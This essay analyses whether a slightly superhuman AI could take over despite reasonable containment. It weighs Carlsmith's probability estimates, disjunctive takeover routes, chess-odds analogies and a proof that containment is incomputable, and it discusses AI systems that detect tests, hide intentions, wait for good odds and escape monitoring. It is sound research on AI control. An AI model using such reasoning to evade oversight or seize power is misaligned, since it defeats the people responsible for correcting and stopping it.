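"A minimally superhuman AI could take over despite reasonable containment" can mean two things. It may mean that there is some reasonable form of containment from which the AI would probably take over, or that it would probably take over from every reasonable form. Let F(a, c) mean that AI *a*, if it tried, would have at least probability *p* of taking over from reasonable containment *c*. The weaker claim is ∃c F(a, c), and the stronger one is ∀c F(a, c).

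One example is enough to prove the weaker claim, that some containment would fail. The stronger claim is that every reasonable arrangement would fail, so a single reliable one would disprove it. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 showed that one leading company's precautions had failed to hold its agents. But the agents did not take over the world, and other precautions might have held them, so the incident does not show that every reasonable arrangement would fail to prevent a takeover.

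The meaning of "reasonable" matters for the same reason. The weaker claim is easy to accept if the word covers the habits of a careless start-up, and the stronger claim is very hard to defend if it also covers a facility where people review every output before it is released. Someone who uses the careless start-up as an example and then concludes that containment doesn't work has moved from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

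The answer also depends on whether we choose the AI or the containment first. For every form of containment, we can probably imagine an AI able to defeat it (∀c ∃a F(a, c)), since we can always imagine a better AI. It doesn't follow that a single AI could defeat every form of containment (∃a ∀c F(a, c)). The thought experiment fixes the AI first, at a level just above the best human groups, so we can't replace it with a stronger one whenever the defences improve.

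Strong claims about superintelligence often assume an AI much more capable than a minimally superhuman one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, or gorillas trying to control humans. They say little about what containment or response they have in mind, but they may not need to, because the superintelligence they imagine could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. The details of the defences might hardly matter against such an AI, but they could decide the outcome against a minimally superhuman one, where the comparison with small children gives little guidance.

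Rendall and colleagues also discuss a complaint by the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That seems right, but the probability of such a threat is hard to estimate. A minimally superhuman AI is easier to conceive of, because we know roughly what the best human groups can do and can ask what something slightly better would achieve.

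The answer also depends on whether the question is about one deployment or many. If an AI had a 1% chance of taking over from each of 100 deployments, and the deployments were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 63%. They would not really be independent, because copies of one model would share the same weaknesses and people would tighten security everywhere after a failed attempt. Still, an AI that would probably fail in any particular company might be much more likely to succeed in at least one of many.

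### Two cases with the conditions filled in

The following two cases involve the same minimally superhuman AI, and both could pass for "reasonable containment".

| Condition | A supervised day | A commercial year |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The AI runs for one day, and the takeover must be complete by the end of it | The AI runs for one year, and the takeover must be complete by the end of it |
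| Computing resources | A fixed amount | An amount that grows with demand |
| Access | A few staff and approved tools | Many customers and the systems they connect |
| Safeguards | People and software monitor it continuously | Software monitors it, and people check a sample |
| Defenders' response | Staff halt it within minutes of an alarm | The company investigates before interrupting service |
| Self-improvement | Its weights stay fixed and it trains no successor | It helps with AI research under ordinary review |

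Each case calls for different evidence. For the supervised day, the most useful evidence comes from testing the arrangement. Developers can stage misbehaviour and record how often the monitors notice it, then measure how long a halt takes once someone orders it. They can also test what the AI can do in a day with its weights fixed. Forecasts of the speed of AI research are almost irrelevant, because no one, including the AI, will improve it before the day ends.

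The AI may recognise these tests and behave differently during them. The developers also have to be sure that the halt would work against an AI that tries to avoid being halted, which is harder to show than that it works on a cooperative one. But they can at least repeat the tests, and the question they are trying to answer is fairly narrow.

Laboratory tests are much less informative about the commercial year. The AI's ability to pursue a plan over months and learn from what happens becomes important, so the weakness in learning that Patel sees in current models would matter far more than in a single day. Useful evidence would also include how long problems in deployed systems go unnoticed, and whether companies interrupt a profitable service when something looks wrong. Forecasts about AI research matter too, because the AI would be helping with that research.

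Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a reason not to rely too heavily on a good record during such a year. An AI with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of being caught. Six months without incident would be good evidence about an AI too impatient or incompetent to hide its intentions, but much weaker evidence about the AI in the thought experiment, which is skilled enough to wait.

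The commercial year also makes "minimally superhuman" harder to define. At the present pace of AI development, other companies would probably release better systems within the year. Those systems might help defenders or cause trouble of their own. Either way, an AI that was just ahead of the best human groups in January might be behind them by December. An estimate for the commercial year therefore depends partly on developments elsewhere in the world, while an estimate for the supervised day depends mostly on one AI and the people watching it.

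No single figure for "reasonable containment" could describe both cases, because a person could consistently think the AI would almost certainly fail in the first and have a good chance of succeeding in the second.

### The chance of success and the chance of takeover

Both cases assume that the AI makes an attempt. The overall probability that such an AI takes over is lower, because someone has to build and deploy it and it has to try:

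P(takeover) = P(deployed) × P(attempt | deployed) × P(success | attempt)

Only the last factor is the answer to the thought experiment. Published estimates are usually of the whole product, or something even broader, so someone can give a low estimate of the risk from AI without expecting people to win the contest.

Carlsmith's 2021 report is a good example because it sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. The report concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can plan and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports how superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, judged the same premises.

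| Premise, given those before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People are able to build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
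| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises are true | about 5% | 1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's first four probabilities gives about a 13.5% chance that AI systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage. He assigns a 40% chance to the fifth premise, that the AIs then go on to disempower humanity, which reduces the total to about 5.4%. The sixth premise reduces it to about 5.1%, in line with his overall estimate of 5%.

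The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises. They thought it more likely that people would build these systems and have trouble making them safe. Their overall estimate is lower because they gave lower probabilities to the last three. The widest gap is on disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. The gap on the final premise is also large, but Carlsmith considers that premise largely an ethical question. Much of the factual disagreement is therefore about whether AIs that misbehave would do enormous damage and whether people could then stop them.

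The disempowerment premise is the closest of the six to P(success | attempt), but it covers all the world's power-seeking systems together, over decades, while the thought experiment is about one AI with a time limit. It also assumes that AIs have already done over a trillion dollars of damage. Such AIs are probably more capable, or less well guarded, than most, but by then the whole world would be alert to the danger. So neither Carlsmith's 40% nor the superforecasters' 5% can serve as an estimate for a minimally superhuman AI in containment.

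All these numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith's original estimate ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high ones. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to above 10%, but the note announcing this gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether Carlsmith now thought AIs were more likely to try or more likely to succeed.

Splitting a forecast into many steps may also push the answer down. Forecasters can forget to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and they may avoid giving any single step a probability near 100%. The superforecasters' separate figures multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six premises together. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match is only limited reassurance, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions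 consistent.

An AI that waits for good odds will succeed in a larger share of its attempts. For example, the same AI might be deployed ten times, once with poor containment, where an attempt would succeed 60% of the time, and nine times with better containment, where it would succeed 2% of the time. If the AI had to try in a deployment picked at random, its chance of success would be 7.8%. If it tried only where it was more likely than not to succeed, its chance would be 60%, but it would try in only one of the ten deployments.

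The thought experiment resembles the first arrangement because it places the AI in a given deployment and assumes that it tries to take over. Real attempts by a careful AI would be more like the second, and would succeed more often than the thought experiment suggests. This assumes that the AI can judge its own chances, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explicitly supposes that the AI's estimate is at least decently accurate. An overconfident AI would also try in some of the nine well-guarded deployments, where it would nearly always fail.

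## Does having many possible routes make success likely?

Carlsmith's argument requires all six of its premises to be true, so each added premise lowers the overall estimate. Many writers on AI risk object to this approach because they think an AI would have several ways to win and need only one, so each extra route should raise the estimate. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, explains that a disaster that needs several conditions at once is at most as likely as the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions would cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

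### The argument, premise by premise

Kaj Sotala developed this disjunctive argument in detail in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). He was answering critics who said that takeover stories require a whole series of events: the AI escapes, then becomes powerful, and does so before anyone notices. Some analysts do model the danger this way. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), for instance, describes a sequence that ends with an AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage and then using it. Sotala replied that several pathways could each be enough, so people would have to deal with all of them. MIRI makes the same point from the attacker's side in *The Problem*, which says that a superintelligence could prepare and attempt many approaches at once, and that only one has to work.

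For a minimally superhuman AI, the argument needs five premises:

1. There are several distinct routes to takeover.
2. Each gives this particular AI a real chance.
3. Success on any one of them is enough.
4. If one route fails, or people block it, the others stay mostly open.
5. The AI can try several routes, or can tell beforehand which one would work.

Published lists of routes are of limited help with the first two premises, because most of them describe how an AI could become vastly superior. Sotala's 2016 list has four entries. In a "hardware overhang", plenty of computing power is already available when someone discovers how to run AI on it efficiently. In a speed explosion, machines design ever faster machines, and in an intelligence explosion they design ever cleverer ones. The fourth entry is a gradual shift of power as society hands more of its work to AI systems. An AI with fixed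 computing power and no means of improving itself can use none of the first three, and the fourth requires society to hand work to many systems over years.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also argues disjunctively that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, since any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. The thought experiment already assumes that the AI outperforms humans, so these advantages can't be counted again as routes to takeover.

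Sotala's later *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) fits the minimal case better. He points out that an AI would not have to be superhuman at everything if it had the "crucial capabilities" for taking over. He concentrates on three broad categories (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and says that others no doubt exist. He separately lists the ways an AI might become free to act. It might escape, people might release it deliberately, or it might stay officially confined while people did whatever it advised.

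The third premise needs care when applied to this list. Sotala chose the three capabilities because an AI could use them to do major damage, and he distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a "major" one, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. A capability might give an AI only a major advantage, and a catastrophe on that scale would not be a takeover if people still governed the world afterwards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar argument, from several independent catastrophic risks, to oppose an international race. Its threshold is 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and its list includes people's misuse of obedient AI. Such misuse may be a good reason not to race, but it does not give a hostile AI another way to take over.

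Sotala's two lists also have to be combined, since an AI needs both a crucial capability and the freedom to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three capabilities and three ways of becoming free, that each independently has a 50% chance of being good enough, and that any capability works with any kind of freedom. The AI then has an 87.5% chance of succeeding on each list and a 77% chance of succeeding on both, compared with 25% if each list had only one item. But if security reduced the chance of each way of becoming free to 10%, the total would fall to 24%, and adding more capabilities could not raise it above 27%.

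### What the arithmetic assumes

The argument is at its most impressive when the routes are independent, meaning that the failure of one tells us nothing about the others. Imagine ten such routes, each with a 20% chance of success. The AI fails only if all ten fail, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

Ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, would give the AI about an 89% chance that at least one works. Most of that result comes from the assumption of independence. Without it, the chance could be anywhere from 20%, if the routes always succeed or fail together, to 100%, if they succeed in different enough circumstances that at least one always works.

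In practice many routes would share a requirement. All of them might depend on the AI getting past its containment, or on its being good at carrying out long plans. Suppose every route needs the same condition, which holds 30% of the time, and each route has an independent 20% chance of success when it does. With ten routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89% if the condition holds, but only about 27% overall (0.3 × 0.89).

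| Number of routes | Fully independent | All dependent on one condition that holds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 49% | 15% |
| 10 | 89% | 27% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 30% |

The right-hand column can never go above 30%, however many routes there are, because they all depend on a condition that holds 30% of the time. Part of the drop from 89% to 27% is because each route is less likely to work. A route that works 20% of the time when the condition holds has only a 6% chance overall. Ten independent routes with a 6% chance each would give a 46% chance that at least one works. The remaining drop, from 46% to 27%, occurs because the routes tend to fail together.

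Dependence between routes can also help the AI. Sotala says his routes are not mutually exclusive and can support one another. An AI that gained money or allies on one route could use them on the next. Blocking one danger may also make another worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the most advanced models, which guards against some disasters but can concentrate power in a few hands. The essay is about AI risks in general, but applied to one hostile AI, its point is that defenders can't assume they can reduce every route's chances at the same time.

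Each route also depends on a chain of steps. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes of five steps each. If every step has a 70% chance of working, given that the earlier steps worked, each route has a 17% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. That total falls to 55% if each step has a 60% chance, and to 27% if each has a 50% chance. Nobody can tell a 50% step from a 70% step when no AI has ever done it, yet that difference decides whether the AI is likely to fail or likely to succeed. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* says that a model combining required steps with alternative routes is more realistic than one with only steps or only routes. Its probabilities are no easier to estimate, though.

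The AI may also not get ten attempts, even though ten would give it a much better chance of success than one. Suppose it tries its ten independent routes one after another, and each failure has some chance of alerting people who then stop it for good.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends all later ones | Total chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

This is presumably one reason why MIRI imagines a superintelligence pursuing its approaches simultaneously. But preparing ten attempts at once also gives defenders ten chances to discover what the AI is doing. If each preparation had an independent 10% chance of being noticed in time, and one discovery were enough to stop them all, the AI would remain unnoticed only 35% of the time, and its overall chance of success would be about 31%. A minimally superhuman AI on limited computers would also have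 to divide its effort among the ten attempts, which would probably make it worse at each.

If the AI could tell beforehand which of the ten routes would work, if any, it would need only one attempt and would have an 89% chance of success. If it could not tell them apart, one attempt would have a 20% chance. The benefit of having many routes therefore depends on how well the AI can judge, from inside its containment, plans it has never been able to practise. A vastly superior mind might do this almost perfectly, but there is less reason to expect that of an AI slightly better than a good general staff.

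### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Some pessimists think listing routes is unnecessary, because one can predict that a stronger player will win without knowing how it will win. People often call this idea Vinge's law. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves that name for the rule that a fictional character can't be smarter than the author. Vinge ran into this problem as a young writer, when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

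Vinge's Principle, as defined on Arbital, is that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move next, you could play at least as well as it does by making the same moves. Yet the stronger a program is, the more confident we become that it will win.

A thought experiment shows how you can be unsure of a player's moves but confident about the result. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine then plays by drawing moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you would bet on Deep Blue and against the random player because you know how each one chooses its moves. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good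 one whose strength you missed, while a surprising move from the random player is probably a blunder.

*The Problem* applies this to the world as a whole. It quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, describing the world as a larger chess board on which machines will at some point make better moves than people. MIRI adds that a smarter opponent is even harder to outmanoeuvre in real life, where there are far more options. People could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of the possible ones.

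The principle is sound, but a bet on Deep Blue also relies on features of chess that a contained AI would not be guaranteed: the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and they start with equal forces.

Changing the rules could help either side. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice facing a strong chess program, who can't foresee its moves but knows that it won't upset the board. An AI loose in the world might do the equivalent. The people guarding it might too, since they can switch off the computer, which ends the game and takes no skill at the game.

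There is also a limit to how surprising the AI's moves can be. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long blog essay on AI risk, discusses the stronger claim that people can't even conceive of the kinds of action a superintelligence would take. This is usually illustrated by saying that someone in the tenth century, asked for ways to cool a room, would never have thought of air conditioning. Nintil replies that the example works because people then didn't know the relevant physics, whereas we roughly know the laws of physics and can foresee at least the broad aims of a hostile AI, such as gaining resources and protecting itself. The reasoning behind its plans might be alien, but the main steps probably wouldn't be. An AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however clever it was.

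The effect of hidden information is harder to assess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. That seems right about secrets if the AI can keep its own. But unlike a chess program, which sees the whole board, a contained AI may not know what its monitors record or whether it is being tested, and its opponents can read much of what it writes.

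### Starting with fewer pieces

titotal tested the assumption of equal forces. Chess players have ratings, known as Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player 100 points ahead should score about 64%, and one 600 points ahead about 97%. titotal's estimated rating was 1100, against 3549 for the program Stockfish 14, which implied roughly one win in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, by avoiding serious blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. A missing rook was barely enough, and titotal needed about fifty games to win one. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

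Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued that a chess amateur "cannot expect to win" against a superior opponent and that the details of the fight therefore don't matter. titotal replies that an amateur can expect to win with an extra queen. If people discover a hostile AI early, they may have a far larger advantage, because the AI will still depend on them for electricity and computers.

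Later results are less comforting, because Stockfish had not trained to play from such positions and engines that have are much better at it. In *Man and machine*, McShane (2025) reports that one of these engines, playing without a knight, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 points to 2 in very fast games. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes 31 slow games from November 2025 in which a related engine played without a rook against strong players, two of them international masters. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, keeping positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. According to the project, a human would need to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games against the version that plays without its queen. An amateur like titotal would presumably lose nearly all such games.

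So no fixed amount of material cancels a given lead in skill, and the amount needed depends partly on how much time the players have. The rook-odds engine performed at a rating of 2909 in games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, but at 2321 when its opponents had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move. The Leela Chess Zero project puts the difference at about 600 points, enough to turn an even match into a rout. If anything here carries over to AI takeover, it is that defenders with time to think can hold an advantage they would lose if hurried.

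However, all these engines are far better than their opponents, while a minimally superhuman AI is by definition only slightly better. A chess player rated 100 points above the world champion would be the best in history, but would score only 64% against the champion in an even match. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, has valued an extra knight at around 1,000 points when the weaker player is near international master level. By that measure, the stronger player would effectively be 900 points weaker than the champion when playing without a knight, and would score less than 1%. Kaufman's figure may be too high against engines built to play without a knight, and Elo predictions are crude over large gaps. But even if the knight were worth only 300 points, the stronger player would score about 24%.

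That calculation is a better model of the thought experiment than Stockfish against an amateur, but it is still only a model. Nobody knows what a knight corresponds to in a contest between an AI and its developer, and titotal says the same about the queen. Readers of the experiment also objected that a clever AI would hide the contest from people until it had won, in which case an extra queen would not help them.

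### A poll about known technology

Arguments about routes often stall because the examples involve technology that doesn't exist, such as advanced nanotechnology. To avoid this, an essay on Nintil leaves such technology out. Its AI can't improve itself much, discovers no revolutionary science and manipulates people no better than the most skilled con artist. The AI's only advantages are speed, memory and better planning, but the essay still finds plenty of risk. However, the essay also assumes that the AI can think a hundred times faster than a person and that its makers took no safety measures, which puts it in a stronger position than the AI considered here.

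In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used similar restrictions in a series of Twitter polls. He asked respondents to suppose that a superintelligence was loose on the internet and aimed to kill everyone. It was smarter and much faster than people and could copy itself if it had the computing power, but it could not improve itself or invent anything fundamentally new. It followed a ten-step plan simple enough for any human to understand, which was roughly to acquire resources and people's cooperation, prevent rival superintelligences, accumulate power, avoid a shutdown, take control, automate the infrastructure it needed and kill everyone. For each step, respondents judged how likely it was to work if the earlier steps had worked. They could answer more than 90%, 50–90% or probably not, or just see the results.

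On the plan as a whole, 34.1% of respondents thought the AI was favoured to succeed and 49.1% thought it wasn't, or about 41% and 59% of those who gave an opinion. The most disputed of the early steps was preventing rival superintelligences, which 43.7% thought would probably work and 48.6% thought would not. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the crux. He considered the rest of the plan close to certain to succeed once the AI had no rivals, and was surprised that so many people disagreed. About a third of respondents expected humans to survive even if the AI already controlled the world, had automated everything it needed and wanted everyone dead.

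The answers are inconsistent as probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps gives the AI much worse odds than respondents gave it overall, and roughly the same 30% of people seem to have rejected each of the last five steps. Mowshowitz concluded that they were not really answering the conditional questions. The research group AI Impacts warns of a similar habit, which it calls the "general factor of doom". When someone's answers to many specific questions are suspiciously correlated, they may be giving their overall view each time. The poll suggests that optimists do this too.

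Mowshowitz's respondents chose to take part and came largely from his readership, and he calls the sample unusual and biased. The results don't show what the public thinks, let alone whether the plan would work. The poll is also a poor guide to the minimal case, because its AI had already escaped and was orders of magnitude faster than people. The AI also had to kill everyone to succeed, so a respondent who expected it to rule over survivors forever should have answered no. Finally, the poll asked about only one plan, and Mowshowitz worried afterwards that people might think such a modest plan was the best the AI could do.

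### When one story fails

James Fodor has made the opposite complaint, that published takeover stories are too vague about the hard parts. Fodor examined three accounts from 2022, by Yudkowsky and the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, and found that they had not taken three questions seriously enough.

More intelligence may not speed up science as much as takeover arguments suppose. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific and economic progress has not obviously accelerated. Fodor thinks that data, instruments and institutions often limit research more than brainpower does. Programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves are a misleading comparison, because scientific research has no equivalent of self-play.

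Fodor also doubts that an AI could quickly develop and build new weapons, since this takes factories, materials, repeated testing and practical know-how. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to full production, and Fodor sees no reason why better planning would greatly shorten such timelines, especially for work done in secret.

The last question is how an AI would win the loyalty of large numbers of people. Fodor argues that conquerors such as Napoleon relied on personal presence and a record of accomplishments as well as intelligence. An AI that communicated through text and video would lack that presence and record, and a human front man could betray it. If it paid people for their support, governments could freeze its accounts.

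One commenter replied that people have often held power by controlling the official ruler, and that an AI trained on the whole internet and on conversations with millions of users would have had plenty of practice dealing with people. The commenter also argued that intelligence can partly replace experiments in developing technology. An AI might have many advanced technologies to choose from, and would need only one where it could skip most of the testing. The commenter guessed that the most advanced of them might arrive between a day and five years after human-level AI, so an AI with a one-year time limit could either succeed or fail.

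The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened Fodor's general doubt about faster research. His point about factories and testing still stands, because mathematics needs no laboratory. That point matters less if the AI needs no new technology. Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous, but his argument relies on a very large population of them, which would need a great deal of computing power.

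Believers in the disjunctive argument usually answer such criticism by saying that refuting one story doesn't refute the class. Sotala makes the point fairly. Critics are right that a specific story has many "burdensome details", each of which makes it less likely, but the claim that some such story will come true doesn't depend on any one story. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of success, ruling one out reduces the chance that at least one succeeds only from 89% to 87%. Ruling out five still leaves 67%.

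Pointing to other possible routes is a much weaker answer when a criticism applies to something the stories have in common. If Fodor is right that new weapons take years to develop, every quick route that needs them fails. People also presumably publish some of their best stories, so if several fail on inspection, we should have less confidence in the ones nobody has described. Writers sometimes withhold a more plausible route because describing it would be dangerous. That can be a good reason, but readers can't give an undisclosed route much weight.

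A long list of routes can also make success look likely when it isn't. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) places Microsoft somewhere between powerless agents and agents that could easily take over the world. It would be hard to shut off, but it can't easily conquer anyone. A strategist could list many ways for a company like Microsoft to gain power, give each a 20% chance, and conclude that it would probably rule the world if it tried. Almost nobody would believe this. An AI slightly better than the best human organisations is not far from Microsoft on that scale, so anyone who argues that it would probably succeed has to identify what it has that Microsoft lacks. The number of routes isn't enough, because Microsoft has most of them too. A more plausible advantage is having copies that all pursue the same goal and never defect.

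Barnett and colleagues' main complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's account of what AIs will want concerns evidence. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence for inspection, but they consider a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and none that people can test on earlier systems. The same standard can also apply to claims about what AIs will be able to do. "It would find another way" is unfalsifiable if no number of blocked routes would lower the speaker's estimate of the AI's chances, and so is "People would find a way to stop it" if no number of successful attacks would raise that estimate.

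Either claim can be tested. If unforeseen routes are plentiful, AIs in staged contests should often win in ways the organisers had not listed, and closing the listed routes should make little difference to how often they win. If closing them brings the success rate close to zero, and this continues as the AIs improve, we should be less confident that other routes exist. Such results would be harder to dismiss for a minimally superhuman AI, which would be only a little ahead of the last systems tested, than for a vastly superior one, since people can always say that it would find routes that weaker systems missed.

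## How much does containment change the odds?

If every route to takeover starts with getting past containment, strong containment limits the AI's chances no matter how many routes there are. The difficulty is containing the AI while it does useful work, since people could contain it perfectly by switching it off.

### What safety costs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of an AI inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. If the AI has no other connection to the world, it can't harm or help anyone. Today's commercial deployments are close to the opposite extreme, since one model may serve millions of people at once. The model could do harm through the same channels that make it useful.

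Bostrom discusses four ways to limit what an AI can do. Boxing restricts what it can sense and act on, and stunting gives it worse hardware or data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it seems to be getting dangerous, and incentives make it depend on rewards that people control. Most of these also make the AI less useful. A boxed AI can't book a flight, a stunted one makes more mistakes, and a tripwire will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

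The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested a much stricter form of containment, in which the AI may answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576), which might be enough to help a doctor narrow a diagnosis. But conveying a thousand-line program would take tens of thousands of answers, so nobody would buy a coding assistant that worked this way.

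Keeping an AI safe therefore sacrifices more usefulness on some tasks than on others. A mathematician could accept only formal proofs from an AI, which an ordinary program can check line by line, and still get most of what mathematicians want from it. A company that uses an AI to advise its customers has no such program, because no one knows how to check automatically whether advice is good. The first restrictions also tend to reduce usefulness less than later ones. A coding assistant rarely needs to see the payroll, but it becomes much less useful if it can't run the code it writes.

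### A proof about programs in general

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. Their proof builds on the 1930s result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

A decision problem is a question that has a yes-or-no answer for each possible input. It is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. The halting problem is to determine, given any program and its input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no algorithm can do this in every case.

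The usual explanation supposes that such an algorithm, H, exists. A programmer could then write a program, C, that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. C runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When C is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

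To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it to run otherwise. This takes two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
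- Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE, and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

The second function is easy to write if the first exists. The proof that the first can't exist has five steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody by itself, because T is a purely mathematical machine with no connection to the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. It first runs T on I. When T has finished, it runs HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
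3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the second instruction and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on input I.
4. Now suppose that Harm exists and is always right. Applied to HaltHarm, it would return TRUE exactly when T stops:

   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⇔ T stops on input I.

5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and every I. Since no algorithm can do that, Harm can't exist.

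Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction because it turns every case of a problem known to be unsolvable into a case of the new problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans(). Anyone checking such a machine might therefore have to deal with any version of HaltHarm, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

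### What the proof leaves open

The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on whether a particular AI would escape. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for all programs and all inputs. The answer for one program with one input may still be easy to find. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will stop.

A problem can be undecidable in general while people keep solving individual cases, although the methods they need become more complicated without limit. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss one example, the busy beaver. Consider all the simple machines that have a given number of internal states, start with a blank tape and eventually stop. The busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 mathematicians knew them only for machines with fewer than five states. About 40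 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion from the example. They reason that if such tiny machines are so hard to analyse, determining whether a superintelligent program can harm people must be harder still. That seems right if the inspector has to predict exactly what the program will do. But a guard often doesn't need an exact prediction, just as a bank can limit how much a cashier can steal without knowing whether the cashier is honest.

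The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires Control to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. The theorem shows that no guard can do both perfectly. A guard could still block every harmful program by blocking everything, or by approving only programs he could prove harmless, but either way he would turn away some harmless ones.

Engineers already work this way when they use formal verification, which proves that a program has some desired property. It handles only restricted kinds of programs and inputs, and is used in train scheduling, among other things. Alfonseca and colleagues object that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, because people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which requires information about the whole world. The objection is reasonable for an AI with those tasks,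 but much weaker for one that only proves theorems.

A more basic gap is that the proof assumes the program has a harmful operation, HarmHumans(), and shows that nobody can always predict whether the program will use it. But containment is largely an attempt to remove such operations. An AI that can only send formal proofs to a checker has no obvious equivalent of HarmHumans(), unless someone uses a proof to do something dangerous. The theorem doesn't settle whether a real system's restrictions remove every harmful option, which is a question for engineers.

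Time limits also matter because they remove the obstacle posed by the halting problem. That problem is unsolvable because some programs might run forever, but you can find out whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for a billion steps. An AI that runs for one day can complete only a limited number of steps. The remaining difficulty is that nobody can simulate the world accurately enough to foresee all the consequences of what an AI does in a day.

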